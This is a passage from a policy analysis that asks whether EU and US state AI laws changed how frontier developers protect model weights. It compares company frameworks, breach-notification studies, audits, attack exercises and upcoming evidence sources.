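Now suppose the same person wants to know whether the law changed how xAI protects its weights, and starts with a belief of 30% that it did. If it did, the chance of finding the term is again 0.8. If the law changed only the text, the chance is still 0.7, because a company that merely wanted to look compliant would use the Code's vocabulary too. The belief barely moves, from 30% to 33%:

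(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.33

The results depend more on the gap between the two probabilities than on their exact values. If the chance of an accidental match were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the first result would still be 80%. The second result would stay low as long as its two probabilities were close, which they should be, because writing "Security Goal" takes almost no effort.

Finding more borrowed terms in company frameworks would add little evidence. Three independent pieces of evidence as strong as this one would raise the probability that the law changed practice from 30% to only about 39%, and the borrowings are not independent, since companies share whole sentences. Raising the probability from 30% to 90% would take evidence about 21 times as likely if the law changed practice as if it changed only the text. An internal budget request for encryption hardware "to meet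 Appendix 4" might be strong enough.

### Comparing two documents from one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document and a separate voluntary policy. Comparing a company's two documents avoids some of the problems with Meta or Naver, because the company's models, competitors and security team are the same for both. Material that appears only in the compliance document is more likely to come from the law, while anything found only in the voluntary policy probably has another cause.

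OpenAI's compliance document contains the headings from Appendix 4. Its promise to pause development was in its voluntary policy, where it also planned to put its August 2026 controls. The law therefore seems to have influenced how OpenAI describes its general protections, while the company's own policy and the Hugging Face incident better explain the strictest new measures.

Anthropic's withdrawn promise about state attackers was likewise in its voluntary policy, which suggests that the law did not cause the retreat.

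The method has limits. OpenAI wrote the two documents 13 months apart, so some of the differences may be due to the passage of time rather than the law. OpenAI may also have left a real control out of the compliance document for fear of liability, in which case the comparison would understate the law's effect. And a company uses the same servers whether it is meeting a legal duty or following its own policy, so a control that appears in both documents could have started with either.

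The method also does not work for xAI or Meta, which each have one framework. A researcher would have to compare versions of each framework over time, which brings back the problem of timing.

### How researchers studied breach notification laws

A better test was possible for American data breach laws, which require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. California's law took effect in 2003, and another 44 states had followed by the end of 2009, most of them between 2005 and 2008. Because states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that already had a law with those that did not yet.

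Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Their estimate in an earlier draft, which describes the design in detail, was 5.7% (95% confidence interval: 1.7% to 9.8%).

They used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They divided the eight years into half-years, which gave 16 observations for each of 50 states, or 800 in total. Their model was, in simplified form:

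log(identity theft) = effect of the law + other factors + state + half-year + error

The term for each state accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California's generally high rate of identity theft. The term for each half-year accounts for anything that affects the whole country at once, such as national news coverage. The model also controls for other factors, including income, unemployment, population, related credit laws and reports of other kinds of fraud. This leaves the change that occurs when a particular state's law takes effect.

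The design would fail if states passed laws because identity theft was rising there. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted laws earlier or faster. The timing of a state law depends heavily on legislative calendars and luck. A co-author of California's bill attributed its passage partly to a spelling error, a news story on page three and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator".

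Even so, the study has serious limits, and most of them also apply to AI:

- **Victims reported the thefts themselves.** A new law could make people more aware of identity theft and more likely to report it. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles on the subject.
- **The laws changed the data on breaches.** Companies had to disclose breaches they could previously hide, so the number of known breaches rose. The Code's reporting rule could likewise increase the number of weight thefts the AI Office knows about, even if the true number fell.
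- **Effects crossed state borders.** A national company that improved its security for Californians probably improved it for everyone.
- **The cause of the reduction was unclear.** Companies may have improved their security, or customers may have closed accounts sooner after a warning. Less identity theft does not by itself show better security.

Murciano-Goroff came closer to measuring security itself. He checked how old each company's version of its web server software was, and companies running older versions were more likely to be hacked. After California's law, companies based there used software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, an average gain of about ten days. The law seems to have changed companies' behavior, but only slightly. He notes that the true effect would be larger if the law also influenced companies elsewhere.

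Later researchers disagree about how well the laws worked.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft | 6.1% less |
| Murciano-Goroff | Age of web server software | 1.8% to 2.8% newer |
| Kesari | Reports of identity theft | 3% to 5% fewer under basic laws, about 10% fewer if companies had to notify state regulators |
| *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) | Number and size of breaches, and misuse of data afterwards | No decrease |
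| Hydari and colleagues | Sales at 302 Home Depot stores after a breach | No decline |

Kesari used synthetic control, which combines data from several states without a law into a comparison for the state that passed one. His result on regulators may be relevant to AI, because developers send detailed security descriptions to a regulator under the Code, while SB 53 relies more on public documents. But the parallel is loose, because the laws he studied required companies to report breaches that had already happened.

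Hydari and colleagues found no loss of sales at Home Depot after its breach, one of the largest in retail history. This casts doubt on one way legislators hoped disclosure laws would work, which was by making companies improve their security for fear of losing customers. Similarly, few customers might leave an AI developer over a vague security framework.

Researchers can also ask the people who make the decisions. In *Security-Breach Notification Laws*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a study, based on interviews with seven information security officers, which concluded that having to notify the public led organisations to adopt stronger security standards. Seven interviews cannot measure an average effect, and security officers have an interest in praising laws that help their budgets. But the officers may know why their company bought a particular system, which the statistics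 cannot show.

Researchers still disagree about whether these laws reduced breaches, even with two decades of experience, 50 states to compare and good data on at least some outcomes. For weight security, there are only a handful of companies and no public count of thefts, so researchers cannot yet estimate the law's effect precisely.

### When security rules change practice

If a statistical test is impossible, experience in other industries can still indicate how likely a law is to change practice. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and government contractors. It identified four conditions for widespread compliance: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement.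 When one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

The health sector is an example of a security law enforced with too few investigators. Federal rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act require companies to protect patients' records. Between 2010 and 2023, the office that enforces these rules lost 30% of its investigators and at one point had only 60, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. In 2024, government inspectors found that the office's audits were too narrow to assess protection properly.

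An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical facilities in more than a decade, and that some companies no longer found it relevant. The department's authority to enforce its rules for these facilities expired in 2023. Nuclear regulation is tighter because a plant's operator needs a federal licence that comes with security requirements.

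Payment card companies set up their own scheme, with outside scanners to check merchants' systems. Tests showed that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. The outside evaluations that OpenAI and xAI now cite could miss weaknesses in the same way.

The electricity grid is the closest parallel to AI's move from voluntary promises to law. For years, an industry body set voluntary reliability and security standards that some companies did not fully follow. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Even there, the law's effect is hard to separate from that of the blackout that prompted it.

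By these four conditions, the Code is more likely than SB 53 to change how developers protect weights. The Code has clear requirements, a regulator that receives confidential reports, and large potential fines, though verification depends heavily on companies' own descriptions. SB 53 has enforcement but no minimum standard or routine inspections.

That prediction does not show what either law has achieved. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which kind of regime produced the best security because there was too little public data on how secure the companies were. They also caution against treating every feature of these regimes as best practice, because some were political compromises.

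### Which cause fits each change

The table rates how well four kinds of cause explain the main changes. "Legal" includes preparation for the laws. "Voluntary" means a company's own safety policy, including rules that require more security for more capable models. "Competitive" includes the wish to win customers and government contracts. A cause is a good fit if it explains what changed and is consistent with the timing, and a partial fit if it explains only some of the change or only its timing.

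| Change | Legal | Voluntary | Competitive | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 controls, May 2025 | Partial | Good | Partial | Poor |
| Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework, December 2025 | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| Anthropic withdraws its promise about state attackers, February 2026 | Poor | Partial | Good | Poor |
| Google DeepMind raises its recommended level for misuse risks to SL2+, April 2026 | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
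| OpenAI adopts headings from Appendix 4 and states its controls as facts, May 2026 | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| xAI adopts a Security Goal, June 2026 | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| OpenAI and xAI cite general standards such as SOC 2, May and June 2026 | Partial | Poor | Good | Poor |
| OpenAI strengthens isolation and monitoring, August 2026 | Partial | Good | Poor | Good |
| Anthropic puts controls from its security roadmap into production, 2026 | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor |

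## What evidence is still to come, and what would it show?

New official evidence starts to arrive in January 2027. Most of it will show what developers write about their security and whether they do what they wrote, with much less showing how hard the weights are to steal.

| Date | Source | What it could reveal about weights | What would suggest a legal effect | What would suggest little effect |
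|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Frameworks that comply with New York's RAISE Act | How precisely developers describe their controls | Detail grows on every required topic at once | Developers add New York's name and little else |
| From January 2027 | California's yearly summaries of whistleblower reports | Employees' complaints about security | A complaint leads a company to fix a control | Few complaints, though employees may also be afraid to report |
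| From January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois | State summaries of safety incidents | Only thefts that injured or killed someone | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 2028 or later | First audit reports under Illinois' SB 315 | Whether developers keep their own promises | Auditors find gaps, and companies close them | Companies pass on loose promises they already kept |
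| No fixed date | Decisions by the EU's AI Office | Whether a company's measures meet its Security Goal | A company adds a control at the Office's request | The Office accepts existing controls unchanged |

### New York's demand for detail

The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same large developers as SB 53 and requires a framework on the same ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights. The important difference is the level of detail required. In the California Legislature's wording, a company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

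A company that writes "we restrict access to model weights" has described an approach, but a detailed account would presumably include who can get access, who approves it and when it expires. The act does not define "in detail", but a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement it, and may require companies to publish more or to send it their frameworks. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so it should be able to recognise an empty description of security.

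New York has the same redaction rule as California, so some of the new detail may exist only in the private versions.

To look for an effect of New York's RAISE Act, researchers could compare each company's last framework of 2026 with its first of 2027. The White House Accord could also cause changes, because the auditors and minimum standards that companies agreed to under it are due within a month of January 1, 2027. But the Act's rule applies to all ten framework topics. If a company suddenly gives more detail on all of them, including how it updates its framework and uses outside assessors, the Act is the most likely cause. If it expands only the passages on security and internal controls, the Accord or a recent incident would explain the change at least as well.

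### Illinois' annual audit

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2027, a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement covers only its names, offices, major owners and contacts. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor do not begin until 1 January 2028.

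The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor must see unredacted versions of what the company published, but the company can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could come in late 2028 or even 2029.

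METR describes this as a procedural audit, which checks whether a company followed the required processes and its own framework. Suppose a company's framework requires two people to approve every export of weights, and the auditor finds both approvals for 57 of 60 sampled exports. That result helps show whether the company follows its framework, but the auditor does not have to find out whether an intruder with a stolen administrator account could export the weights without requesting approval.

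The Illinois audits will also be of limited use if companies' commitments are vague. SB 315 uses California's looser wording, "approaches", and an auditor can do little to test a promise to maintain appropriate security. New York requires more detail. If companies write one framework for all three states, that requirement may do more than anything in SB 315 to give Illinois auditors specific commitments to check.

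If a company passed its first audit, researchers would learn little about why, because it might have followed the rule for years or fixed everything in December 2027. A failure followed by a correction would be much better evidence. If the 2028 report listed missing approvals and the 2029 report listed none, the audit would be a likely cause. But findings about weights are among the most likely to be redacted, and the copy that companies send to the state is redacted too.

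In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious audit that would explicitly cover model theft and judge a company's practices against industry best practice as well as its own policies. They define four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. They consider the top two not yet feasible, including the fourth, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They also warn that a finding can go out of date within days or weeks as systems change, which is a problem for a report that comes once a year.

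It is not clear who will do this work. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California is creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state is to certify these organisations by 2028, and that OpenAI paid for the computing credits used in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. SB 315 lets a company pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, so auditors will have a milder version of the same conflict of interest.

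### California's public summaries

California's Office of Emergency Services must report on safety incidents by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text of the act on Counsel Stack.

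This incident report will reveal almost nothing about weight security, because SB 53 covers thefts only if they hurt someone. New York and Illinois copied that condition. A report of zero incidents could mean that security was excellent or that several thefts went undetected.

The Attorney General's summaries of whistleblower reports are more promising, because an employee can report a broken security promise before anyone is hurt. These summaries are also due from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53's special protections cover only certain roles, but METR notes that California law also protects other employees in the state who report a breach of the act to the government. A summary that mentioned even one complaint about access to weights would be informative, though it probably wouldn't name the company.

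How much California's evidence improves depends partly on decisions the state has yet to make. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues write that early choices about how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports will shape the state's approach for years. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. By that standard, a framework too vague to verify fails even if it complies with the act. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which may give the report's ideas some influence there.

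### What the AI Office can obtain

The EU's AI Office can obtain more direct evidence than any of the three states. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to provide its compliance documents and any further information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access to the model through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

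For weight security, the power to demand documents matters more than the power to evaluate models. Evaluating a model shows what it can do, which helps establish how dangerous a theft would be, but not how difficult. Under Article 91, the Office could ask when a company installed a control, who proposed it and what an internal security test found.

The Office may already have a useful dated record in the Model Reports, which describe both current and planned security measures. Officials could compare one company's reports over time to see which planned measures were put into operation and how quickly. They could publish totals without naming companies, for example that four signatories had added hardware protection for encryption keys since their first report. The reports begin only after the Code's duties took effect, so the Office would have to request older documents to establish a baseline.

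### Why counting thefts would mislead

The obvious measure of weight security is the number of stolen models, but it would work badly. The number that outsiders know about depends on three things:

known thefts = actual thefts × share that companies notice × share that they report

A reporting law could increase the number of publicly known thefts even while reducing the number that occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four thefts a year across the industry before the law. Companies notice a quarter of them and report a fifth of those they notice, so the public learns of one theft every five years. The law then halves the number of thefts to two a year, and companies notice half of these through better monitoring and report every one they notice. The public now learns of one theft a year, five times as many as before.

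Even a perfect count of thefts would take years to be useful because thefts are probably rare. If the true rate were one every two years, the chance of a year with no thefts would be about 61%. If a law halved that rate, the chance would rise to 78%. For someone who thought it equally likely that the law had halved the rate or done nothing, a year without thefts would raise the probability that the law had worked only from 50% to 56%.

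### Repeated attack exercises

Hiring people to try to steal the weights would be a much better measure. The ten-person team in the Code's minimum would be a suitable attacker. An outside team with the same budget and time could attack the same company every year and record whether it reached the weights, how long it took and when the company noticed. The company could publish these results without revealing how the team attacked.

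Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not require such simulated attacks. The Code requires them but does not require companies to publish the results or repeat the same exercise.

The exercise has to hold the attacker constant, which is hard because AI tools are making hackers more productive. EUR 1 million will buy a stronger attack in 2028 than in 2027, so a company could improve its defences and still lose the weights faster. One solution is to run each exercise twice, once with the previous year's tools and once with current ones. The first run shows whether the defences improved, and the second shows whether they are keeping up with attackers. Teams also differ in skill and luck, so a single result is weak evidence.

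It is too late to run the exercise for July 2025, but some companies may have older test results. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside experts simulate sophisticated attacks. If they did so before the Code applied, their reports could serve as a baseline.

### Records of why a company acted

Attack exercises can show that security improved, but not why. To learn why, researchers need records of when a company proposed, approved and installed each control. The most persuasive record would be of a request that managers rejected before the law and approved after it. If managers refused to fund dedicated encryption hardware in 2024, but agreed in late 2025 when the security team repeated its request and cited Appendix 4, the Code very probably made the difference.

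A mention of the law in a budget request is weaker evidence, because security staff will cite whatever helps them get funding, even for projects that managers would have approved anyway. The dates matter too. If a company had scheduled a control for early 2027 and brought it forward to July 2026 because of EU fines, the law's effect is only the extra months of protection.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in these records. Before mentioning any law, interviewers would do best to take one control at a time and ask who opposed it and what changed their minds. Former employees may be more candid than current ones. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to governance records and staff. A good auditor with that access could collect this evidence and publish only the conclusions.

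Court documents are useful partly because they were not written for researchers. California's suit against OpenAI could reveal internal messages about security decisions, though the case is about escaped agents and a settlement could keep most of the messages private. Whistleblowers in Illinois may also provide evidence. METR notes that SB 315 changes the state's whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosures of violations without specifying who may receive them, which might cover an employee who goes to the press.

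### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside researchers' control changes the law for some companies or at a particular time. American states created one when they passed breach notification laws in different years. More state laws will not do the same for frontier AI. CSIS lists similar frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but they would apply mostly to the same few developers that California already covers.

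According to DWT, an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, and his policy framework calls for a federal law that overrides them. If SB 53 stopped applying, researchers could see which commitments companies dropped. If a company soon dropped a control it had kept since 2026, that would be the first good evidence that the law had kept companies from weakening their security. Companies might also publish more precise promises once they were no longer liable for breaking them, which would support the theory that liability makes frameworks vaguer.

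A federal law that replaced state laws would be a poor test of their effect, because it would probably impose its own duties. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. A court order suspending a state law would be a better test, because nothing would replace the law and the date would depend on the court's calendar. European duties would remain in either case, so the test would measure only what the state laws add.

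A small, specific change to the Code would be the most useful to researchers. If a revision cut the limit for rechecking access to weights from six months to four, and several signatories promptly switched to four, it would be hard to attribute the switch to competition or a hacking incident. A broader change, such as requiring protection against foreign states, would matter far more for security, but its effects would be much harder to separate from those of other pressures.

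A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would come under SB 53's main duties in January 2028. Researchers could track its security before and after that date. But the company would also have more money and probably more valuable weights by then, which could lead it to improve its security even without the law.

Changing the threshold itself would avoid this problem, because a company could become covered without growing. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If legislators lowered the revenue threshold to $300 million, researchers could compare the newly covered companies with those just below the new line. There may be only one or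 two such companies, so researchers would learn more from dated internal records than from averages.
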